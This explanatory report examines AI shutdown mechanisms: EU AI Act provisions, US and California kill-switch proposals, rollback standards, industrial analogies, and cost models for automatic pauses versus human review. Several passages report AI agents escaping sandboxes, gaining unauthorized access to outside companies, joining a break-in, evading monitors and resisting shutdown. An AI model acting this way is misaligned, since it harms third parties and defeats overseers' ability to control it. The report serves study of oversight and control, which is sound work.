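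#### The rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act limits automatic retraining. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. The developer must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

The bank's lending model has this problem because the bank sees repayments only from people it lends to. If the model wrongly rejects most applicants from one town, the next training set will contain few borrowers from there and little evidence of the mistake. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If 2% of 10,000 rejected applicants got a loan, the bank would have repayment data on 200 people the model had rejected. This would cost money, since some of these borrowers would default.

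The Act sets no numerical limit on feedback, so it is hard to tell how large a sample would be enough. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a model that makes its own forecasts come true, as when a forecast of high default risk leads to a higher interest rate. Such a model's forecasts influence its later training data, but they may be accurate, and the Act refers to biased outputs.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

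### Rollback in Australia

*Statement 36* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI recommends that government agencies automatically restore the last stable version of a system after a "pre-defined critical failure". For any other failure, it recommends that people analyze the problem and decide what to do.

An agency that uses a model to sort benefit claims by urgency could define a critical failure as more than 2% of claims getting no result for five minutes. If a new version crossed that limit, the system would restore the old one. If staff instead noticed that claims from rural areas had moved down the list, they would investigate before deciding, because the new version might be unfair or might have corrected an earlier bias in favor of rural claimants.

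This division fits the evidence on rollback. An agency can easily define crashes and missing results in advance, but not faults like the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Under the standard, people handle those faults, and they have to notice them first.

The statement also recommends a rollout and rollback strategy that protects data and limits corruption, policies for moving traffic between versions, and health checks before a version receives traffic. An agency could run the same checks on the old version before restoring it, because the last stable version is not always safe, as Knight Capital found.

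The standard uses "should" for all of this, so it recommends automation but doesn't require it. Each agency also decides which failures count as critical, so an agency could list very few and still follow the wording while leaving people to handle almost all failures.

### Stopping a system under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. This duty applies from the same postponed dates as the rules on retraining.

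An automatic trigger alone would not satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because a person must also be able to stop the system. A provider can offer both, since the article doesn't prohibit automatic triggers. To reach a safe state after stopping a triage model, a hospital would need a second nurse to take over the work, as well as a stop button.

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend its use, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty depends on somebody's judgment. A hospital could use an automatic trigger to help it comply, but it would have to choose the signal and the threshold itself.

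#### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model from the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Article 93 of the Act uses the word "request" rather than "require", but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

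This power is in force, and a public authority decides whether to use it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, publishes nothing about such cases, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever used the power.

The power would have been of little use against the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI says the model behind the break-in was an internal one that it had never placed on the market. Withdrawing OpenAI's public models would not have stopped the internal test. The Next Web reports that it is unsettled whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents applied.

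### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. This account follows the text that Lieu's office prepared ten days earlier.

The bill would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices. It covers a company only if the company offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules that require these companies to be able to

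- stop inference;
- cut off all users;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version without the same fault might keep a hospital or power company from losing service completely.

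#### When the government could order a stop

The homeland security secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behavior by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The other kinds, which don't require such harm, include interfering with a lawful order to shut the system down, hiding an action from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

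The bill requires more certainty before a stop than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, under which doubt leads to a pause. The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and conclude that an incident has happened. If the secretary is still unsure, the system keeps running unless the company stops it.

A higher bar makes sense for a government order, which may affect millions of users. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the five days the secretary had to respond. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a mistaken week-long shutdown would cost it about $9.6 million in revenue. By the rule p > C/(C + H), if $100 million of harm were at stake, the shutdown would be worthwhile when the alarm had at least a 9% chance of being real. Customers' losses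 would raise that threshold, especially if hospitals or power companies depended on the system.

A bigger weakness is the reporting deadline, which would give companies up to 15 days after becoming aware of an incident. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June had counted as a covered incident, a report filed on the last permitted day would have reached the government on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in at Hugging Face.

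The break-in might not have counted under the bill's definition, which leaves out incidents during structured testing. It began in a test with an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill may therefore not cover the companies' most advanced models while they are still in the laboratory.

#### Enforcement and objections

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The larger fine is almost 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest covered company. But a company that earned $30 billion a year from its system would take in $82 million a day, so it could still profit from keeping the system running after paying the fine. The government could also take the company to court.

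The bill is more lenient about technical defects. A defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company could know for weeks that its stop system did not work and face no penalty. The department would have 90 days to write the binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdown, so companies might have to build the system before they saw the standards.

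The bill makes the secretary responsible for government orders and directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but it sets no fixed time for carrying out an order. These provisions partly answer a critic quoted in Computer Weekly, who objects that nobody has defined who decides, how fast, or what happens if a false alarm shuts down something critical.

The same critic warns that attackers could steal the switch, fake an order or demand a ransom. The bill does not specifically require anyone to verify that an order is genuine, so the department would have to add that requirement in its rules. Verification matters more if a company's software carries out orders automatically, because no employee would be there to question a fake one.

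On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require advanced models to have a kill switch, but the companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate has neither passed the bill nor rejected it in a vote.

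Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyze prescriptions. His worry is reasonable if the law requires only a switch, because a pharmacy that loses its program for detecting dangerous drug combinations needs another way to check prescriptions. A requirement for a safe state, as in the EU's Article 14, would address this better than an exemption for all medical software.

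The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development of AI if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because this power covers development, it could apply to a dangerous training run that the EU's power over the market would not cover.

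As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws. The revised text had not appeared by 26 November.

### California's proposals

California has considered a shutdown law for longer than Congress has. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. He returned to the idea in September 2026 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which refers to AI agents that tried to defeat companies' security protocols. The order is in force but does not require companies to install a kill switch. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law (CBS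 News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

Their recommendations go much further. Companies would have to prepare independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the procedures would cover training runs and autonomous agents as well as users' access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

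Under a California proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, and they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

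The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under the 48-hour deadline, if the 27 June alert had counted as a critical incident, the state would have known about it by 29 June, 12 days before the break-in began. Officials might still have accepted the staff's view that the test could continue.

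A state order would have little effect on copies of a model that other people run on their own servers, because a developer can close its own service but can't recall files that users have already downloaded. Al Bayan reports that the recommendations acknowledge this limit.

None of these recommendations is law. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, by Saxena, reported on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that Newsom wanted it passed before he left office. According to CalMatters, legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December.

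### Whether any rule requires an automatic stop

The rules and proposals on shutdown differ mainly in who decides.

| Rule or proposal | Who decides to stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | In force since 2 August 2026 |
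| AI Kill Switch Act | The company or the homeland security secretary | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Blocked on 16 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Introduced in July 2026 |
| California's recommendations | The company, then state officials | Not law |

None of these laws and standards requires a system to stop without a human decision, though companies can generally automate the steps they are responsible for. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest. Under the bill, the department would only have to consider a framework of graduated responses, which would apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. If it adopted one, it could write a rule requiring companies to slow a system as soon as a monitor raises a certain kind of alert.

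OpenAI plans to do more than these laws and standards require. The Next Web reports that the company told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown and eventually aimed to have fully autonomous procedures for severe problems.

The SEC's market access rule, in force since 2011, requires US brokers with direct access to a stock market to have controls that automatically reject orders above preset credit or capital limits. The rule applies whether an AI model or an ordinary program creates the orders. The SEC found that Knight Capital had broken the rule in 2012 because its account limit could not block orders.

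Such a rule is practical because a broker can calculate the size of an order and its own exposure before sending the order. If the control blocks a legitimate order, a person can raise the limit and resend the order. Nobody can yet measure "loss of control" of an AI model as precisely. Lawmakers could more easily require automatic limits on how much an agent can spend, delete or send in an hour, because an operator can count these without judging the model's intent.

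## Whether a stop should wait for a person

Lawmakers have mostly left the decision to stop an AI system to people, but other industries often automate such decisions. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process in hazardous conditions. The case for treating AI systems the same way depends on four premises.

1. An AI system can do serious harm before a person can respond.
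2. The signal that triggers the stop is accurate enough to act on.
3. A needless stop is cheap, and the operator can reverse it.
4. Nobody can profit from setting off the trigger.

If all four are true, waiting for a person only adds harm. Whether they are true depends on what the system does and how much the trigger stops, so the argument may hold for stopping one agent's session but not a whole service.

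### Can harm outrun people?

Some harm happens faster than a person can step in. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and an agent can delete a database in seconds. Agents can also produce more activity than anyone can follow. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need almost 15 working weeks to read all the messages and files.

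Yet the July incident is a poor example of harm that happened too fast for people to stop. The agents reached the internet three days before the break-in began, and OpenAI did not discover the break-in until 19 July. Anthropic's incidents were slower still. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that the company found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies, but only when it reviewed its past tests. People at both companies had plenty of time to act, but did not know, or did not decide, that they should.

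How quickly a person must respond depends on the costs. Suppose an agent does $1,000 of harm a minute when an alarm is real, and 5% of alarms are real. Pausing the agent during a check costs $5 a minute in lost work, plus $100 to restart it. If the check takes t minutes, leaving the agent running costs an average of

0.05 × 1,000t = 50t dollars,

while pausing it first costs

0.95 × (100 + 5t) = 95 + 4.75t dollars,

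counting the cost of a pause only when the alarm is false. The two are equal when t is about 2.1 minutes. If someone can settle the alarm in one minute, the agent should keep running. If it takes 18 minutes, which is how long OpenAI needed in September just to begin a review, leaving the agent running costs $900 on average and pausing it costs about $180.

This assumes that harm builds up steadily. When one action does all the damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file, even a one-minute check is too slow, and the system has to block the action before it happens.

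### Is the signal accurate enough?

The rule p > C/(C + H) already allows for the fact that most alarms about rare dangers are false, but it leaves out the possibility that the alarm is real and the operator stops the wrong agent. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part of stopping an agent is "knowing which one to stop, in time" (*CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*).

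Let a be the chance that the system picks the right agent when an alarm is real. If stopping the wrong one wastes C and prevents nothing, the rule becomes

p × a > C/(C + H).

If 60% of alarms are real and the system picks the right agent 80% of the time, only 48% of stops halt an agent that is causing a problem. The operator could avoid missing that agent by stopping every agent that might be responsible, but each needless stop would then be much more disruptive.

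Some signals are hard to misinterpret. A model in a sandbox with no internet access should never receive a reply from an outside website, just as the pressure in a refinery's tank should never pass a certain level. A trigger based on such a signal doesn't require anyone to judge what the model intends. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of bad intentions produces much less certain evidence.

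Even a clear boundary helps only if the operator has set it up correctly. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that in Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. A trigger that detects attempts to break through a barrier would not have fired, because there was no barrier. The premise is therefore most plausible for limits that the operator can measure and regularly tests.

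### Is a needless stop cheap and reversible?

Stopping one session by mistake may waste $20 of work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that stopping a model many businesses use could disrupt their work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies would be at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

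These predictions come from people who sell security software. Three large stops that have already happened are better evidence, although none was an automatic shutdown of an AI system.

#### Anthropic's models in June 2026

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

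The government lifted the ban after several weeks, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Customers had no warning or transition period, and Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that users in the UK lost access along with everyone else. CEPA argues that the ban, which Washington intended to prevent cyberattacks, hurt the people who defend computer systems. A security researcher quoted in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called it an own goal for the same reason. These are critics' judgments, and they include no estimate of the harm.

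Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, as Levin points out in *What Anthropic's Export-Control Shutdown Reveals About AI Governance*. Fable and Mythos were also new, so fewer businesses probably relied on them. Losing an older model with no substitute would have disrupted customers' work more.

It is also unclear whether the stop was needed. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

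As in an automatic AI stop, customers lost access to the models, but here officials made the decision. The case is most informative about reversibility. Anthropic could have switched the models back on as quickly as it had switched them off, but it needed the government's permission. Rozenshtein calls the order "standardless", and without a published standard, Anthropic had no clear test to pass. An automatic stop could have the same problem if the operator decides what will trigger it but not what will end it.

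#### AWS in October 2025

On 20 October 2025, AWS's data centers in northern Virginia were recovering from a fault in the address records for one of its databases. AWS's load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, use automatic health checks to find broken equipment and remove it from service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that the checking system had started to use new machines before their network settings were ready, so some checks failed on healthy equipment.

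The system took working capacity out of service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again. This extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered further removals. Some customers began to see connection errors at 5:30 a.m. Pacific time. AWS noticed the problem at 6:52, and at 9:36 its engineers turned off the automatic removals. The working capacity came back and the errors ended.

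A needless stop that would be harmless by itself can do a lot of harm when many others happen at the same time. Suppose a service has ten groups of servers, each running at 70% of its capacity. If a false alarm removes one group, the other nine run at 78% and customers notice nothing. If it removes three, the remaining seven run at 100%. If it removes four, the other six would have to run at 117%, so some requests fail.

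This is the closest of the three cases to an automatic AI stop. Software acted on a false signal without human approval, and it took people four hours to stop it. The main difference is that the health checks tested whether equipment responded, not whether it was behaving dangerously. But an AI monitor could fail in the same way if a faulty update made it flag thousands of harmless sessions at once. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and the same kind of limit would work for an AI monitor.

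#### China's stock market in January 2016

At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading after a large price change. If an index of 300 large companies moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading stopped for the day. The index fell past both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

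A trading halt is meant to give traders time to calm down, but those who expect one have a reason to sell before it starts. Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* that traders may trade earlier as prices near the limit, which makes prices more likely to reach it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how this can happen in a model with optimistic and pessimistic investors. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. They can't sell during a halt, and a further fall in value could ruin them, so they sell some of their shares before the halt begins. Those shares go to the pessimists, who will pay less for them. The price therefore falls faster, and the limit itself makes a halt more likely.

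The theory fits what happened in China, but it can't show how much of the selling the rule caused. Investors also had to worry about bad economic news, a weaker currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. China's two limits were unusually close together, whereas the US has limits at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The US market reached the first limit on four days in March 2020 but never reached the second, and the US kept the rule.

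China's rule resembles an automatic AI stop less than the other two cases do. Traders could all see the index and profit by acting before the halt, whereas customers normally can't see an AI monitor's score. An AI provider could cause a similar rush by announcing what level of suspicious activity would close its service. As activity rose, customers might hurry to finish their work, and the extra traffic could itself look suspicious. Keeping the threshold private avoids this, as does stopping only the agent under suspicion.

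### Can anyone profit from a false alarm?

An outsider who can provoke a false alarm can use an automatic stop to cause an outage. A competitor might do this to win customers, a criminal to extort money from the operator, and an intruder to switch off an AI system that defends a network. The R Street Institute asks whether the US government will now be able to shut down an AI laboratory over any vulnerability, "regardless of who makes the claim". If any such claim automatically triggered a stop, people would have a reason to make false claims.

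An operator's usual tests are less informative when somebody benefits from false alarms. A monitor that raises one false alarm a day in ordinary use may then raise far more. If each alarm stops a whole service at a cost of $8,000, ten false alarms a day cost $80,000.

The operator can remove most of the benefit of deliberately triggering a stop by ending only the session in which the suspicious behavior occurs. Outsiders who misbehave on purpose then mainly interrupt themselves. The operator can also require a second, independent signal before stopping anything larger. Asking a person first helps less than it might seem, since someone who can fool a monitor may also be able to fool a tired reviewer.

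An attacker might also take control of the stop system itself. A 2024 proposal for computer chips that stop working without a valid licence, summarized on Slashdot, includes a warning about this. Putting a person in charge of the switch does not remove the risk, because an attacker could steal that person's credentials.

### How well people make the decision

If any of the four premises is false, the obvious alternative is to have a person approve each stop. But people have weaknesses in this role too. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described many of them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants.

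Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the machine can't. Operators who only supervise a machine get little practice, so they gradually lose the skill to run the process. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the job requires more skill than normal. Because operators get less practice the better the automation works, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training.

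She also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. A reviewer of AI alerts has a similar problem. At the rate calculated earlier, StepShield's better monitor would raise nearly 5,900 false alarms for each real one. Someone who checked 20 of its alerts a day would see a real one about every 295 working days, and might not recognize it by then.

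#### Deferring to the machine

People often accept what an automated system recommends even when they have evidence that it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students noticed it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who watched the instruments without an aid.

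Experts do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often they chose the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | When the AI's rating was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

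A check by a very experienced radiologist would therefore have corrected almost half of the AI's mistakes, while a check by a beginner would have corrected only a fifth. The proportions may be quite different for alerts about AI agents, but the reviewer's experience probably matters there too.

#### Ignoring frequent alarms

Hospitals provide most of the evidence on alarm fatigue, in which people who hear too many needless alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked, 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that nurses at a children's hospital took longer to respond to an alarm if they had received more needless ones in the previous two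 hours.

In The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that human review of AI systems soon fails because people stop paying attention. He uses hospital emergency rooms as an example. This is one manager's opinion, but it agrees with the hospital studies.

None of this proves that a machine should decide alone. Reviewers who approve every alarm automatically only add delay, but reviewers are useful when they have information that the monitor lacks, such as that the "attack" is a planned security test. Inattention also doesn't explain every failure to stop. OpenAI's responders understood the alert of 27 June, but no rule required them to pause.

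### Shutdown as a last resort

OpenAI plans to use autonomous shutdown only for sufficiently serious problems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. The company has good reason to want it after its slow response in June and July. It is harder to judge from outside whether the shutdown's signals are accurate enough. OpenAI's September letter to Congress left out the break-in log that lawmakers had requested, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*.

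AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, emphasizes engineering over a kill switch. In November 2026 he compared the switch to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep as a last resort while relying mainly on the car's other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*. He wants engineers to control what an agent can do, whichever model runs it, and to give it at most the permissions of the person using it, and often far fewer. He compares a model to water that finds any crack in a basement, according to TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026).

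He is right that a good boundary is better than a good stop, since an agent that can't delete a database doesn't need to be stopped from deleting it. But his comparison with cars also supports automatic stops, because many cars now brake by themselves when a crash is imminent. Cicchino (2017) found that cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than similar cars with no such system. Cars that could also brake automatically had 50% fewer.

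Automatic braking has false alarms too. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, self-driving cars may brake suddenly for a shadow. Still, the crash figures show that a last-resort system can act without waiting for a person. Garman's argument is about how often an operator should need to stop an AI system, so it leaves open who should make the decision when a stop is necessary.

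The security company Check Point considers a kill switch the last resort, the Finnish outlet ETN reports, but wants an immediate, automatic stop when an attacker has hijacked an agent, because people can't react fast enough. Check Point thinks it is much more common for an agent to pursue its own task too persistently, for example by deleting files that are in its way. In those cases, the company would rather block the harmful action and suggest a safe alternative so that the agent can finish its work.

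In Check Point's own experiments, this method prevented about as many attacks as blocking dangerous actions did, and agents completed almost as many tasks as they did with no security. The company ran these tests in a research setting, not on a commercial product. It also warns that if security systems interrupt work too readily, users will look for ways around them. A needless stop can therefore make later stops less effective, in addition to the work it loses.

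In their analysis of 12 November 2026 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise and colleagues focus mainly on how much a stop affects. They warn that broader stops, such as cutting power to a data center rather than to one chip, may cause more collateral damage. Before ordering a stop, officials need to know where the incident comes from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to check that it worked.

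An operator can answer these questions in advance for an agent on its own servers, so software can carry out the stop. The operator can't answer them in advance for an agent that has escaped to several other companies' computers. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a broader and more disruptive stop may be justified then, but it would require people to coordinate. Helen Toner, CSET's executive director, warns in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some AI systems may run on computers outside US control, where neither a person nor a program in the US could stop them.

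### Designs between the two

Some commercial products leave the decision to stop an AI agent entirely to people, so an agent that misbehaves at night keeps running until someone stops it. Okta's kill switch for AI agents never acts automatically, even after a policy violation. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorizes it. MuleSoft's software flags an agent automatically, but a person then reviews the agent's history and either quarantines it or clears the flags.

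#### Narrow automatic stops

An operator can let software make small stops by itself, such as blocking a payment or ending a session, but require a person's approval for large ones, such as shutting down a service. All four premises are more plausible for a small stop, which can act before the harm is done, depend on a simple limit, waste little work and give outsiders little to gain.

Many small stops can add up to a large one, as AWS found, so the operator should also limit how many the software can make. But a limit can be dangerous if the threat is real. Software that may stop at most 5% of 1,200 agents an hour, or 60, would need almost 12 hours to stop 700 that had joined an attack. A limit makes sense for a public service that customers depend on, but an internal test is probably better without one, because a needless stop there wastes only computing time.

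#### Default-stop rules and automatic pauses

An automatic pause goes further than a default-stop rule because it stops the activity at once and leaves a person to decide whether to restart it.

The table shows when each option is cheapest, by average cost per alarm, for the agent in the earlier calculation. That agent does $1,000 of harm a minute if an alarm is real, and pausing it costs $5 a minute plus $100 to restart. In this example, a person responds after 10 minutes in 80% of cases and after eight hours in the other 20%, and immediately sees whether the alarm is real. Under the default-stop rule, software pauses the agent if nobody has responded within 30 minutes.

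| Design | 5% of alarms are real | 0.8% are real | 0.1% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | $5,200 | $830 | $100 |
| Default stop after 30 minutes | $1,150 | $580 | $480 |
| Immediate pause, human restart | $590 | $620 | $620 |

For example, if the trigger only sends an alert, a real problem continues for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 480 = 104 minutes and does $104,000 of harm. If 5% of alarms are real, the harm averages $5,200 per alarm. An immediate pause prevents all of this harm, but each false alarm then stops the agent for the same 104 minutes and costs $620.

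The default-stop rule is the cheapest of the three only when between about 0.5% and 1% of alarms are real. Above that range, pausing the agent immediately is cheapest, and below it, an alert alone is. Most of the cost comes from alarms that nobody answers for eight hours. If somebody always responded within 10 minutes, the 30-minute timer would never run out, and an alert alone would be cheapest when fewer than about 1.5% of alarms were real. Paying for a night shift may therefore save more than changing the rule.

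These results depend on the invented costs, and an operator who doesn't know how many alarms are real can't tell which column applies. The cost of an immediate pause hardly changes across the table, while the cost of relying on an alert varies by a factor of 50. An operator who is very unsure about the danger might therefore choose the pause because its cost is more predictable.

#### Who restarts the system

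A person's time is better spent approving restarts than approving stops. Once the agent has been stopped, it is no longer doing harm, so the reviewer can take time to look at the evidence. Requiring a person to approve the restart also avoids what happened at AWS, where software repeatedly removed and restored the same capacity.

Automation bias and alarm fatigue can still affect the decision. Someone who has restarted 50 agents after false alarms may restart the next one without investigating. The operator can send reviewers occasional test alarms with known answers and measure how many they get right. This also gives reviewers the practice that Bainbridge thought supervisors lacked.

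Practice should include stopping the system. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals cited by ITPro, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Homeland Security News Wire recommends "stand-down drills". These resemble the test described earlier for the payment agent, but they involve agents that work together, because testing agents one at a time can miss what a group can do.

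The operator should also write down in advance what the reviewer must establish before a restart. A time limit for the review would keep a mistaken pause from lasting for weeks. When the time runs out, the case should go to someone more senior, and the agent should stay paused until that person decides.
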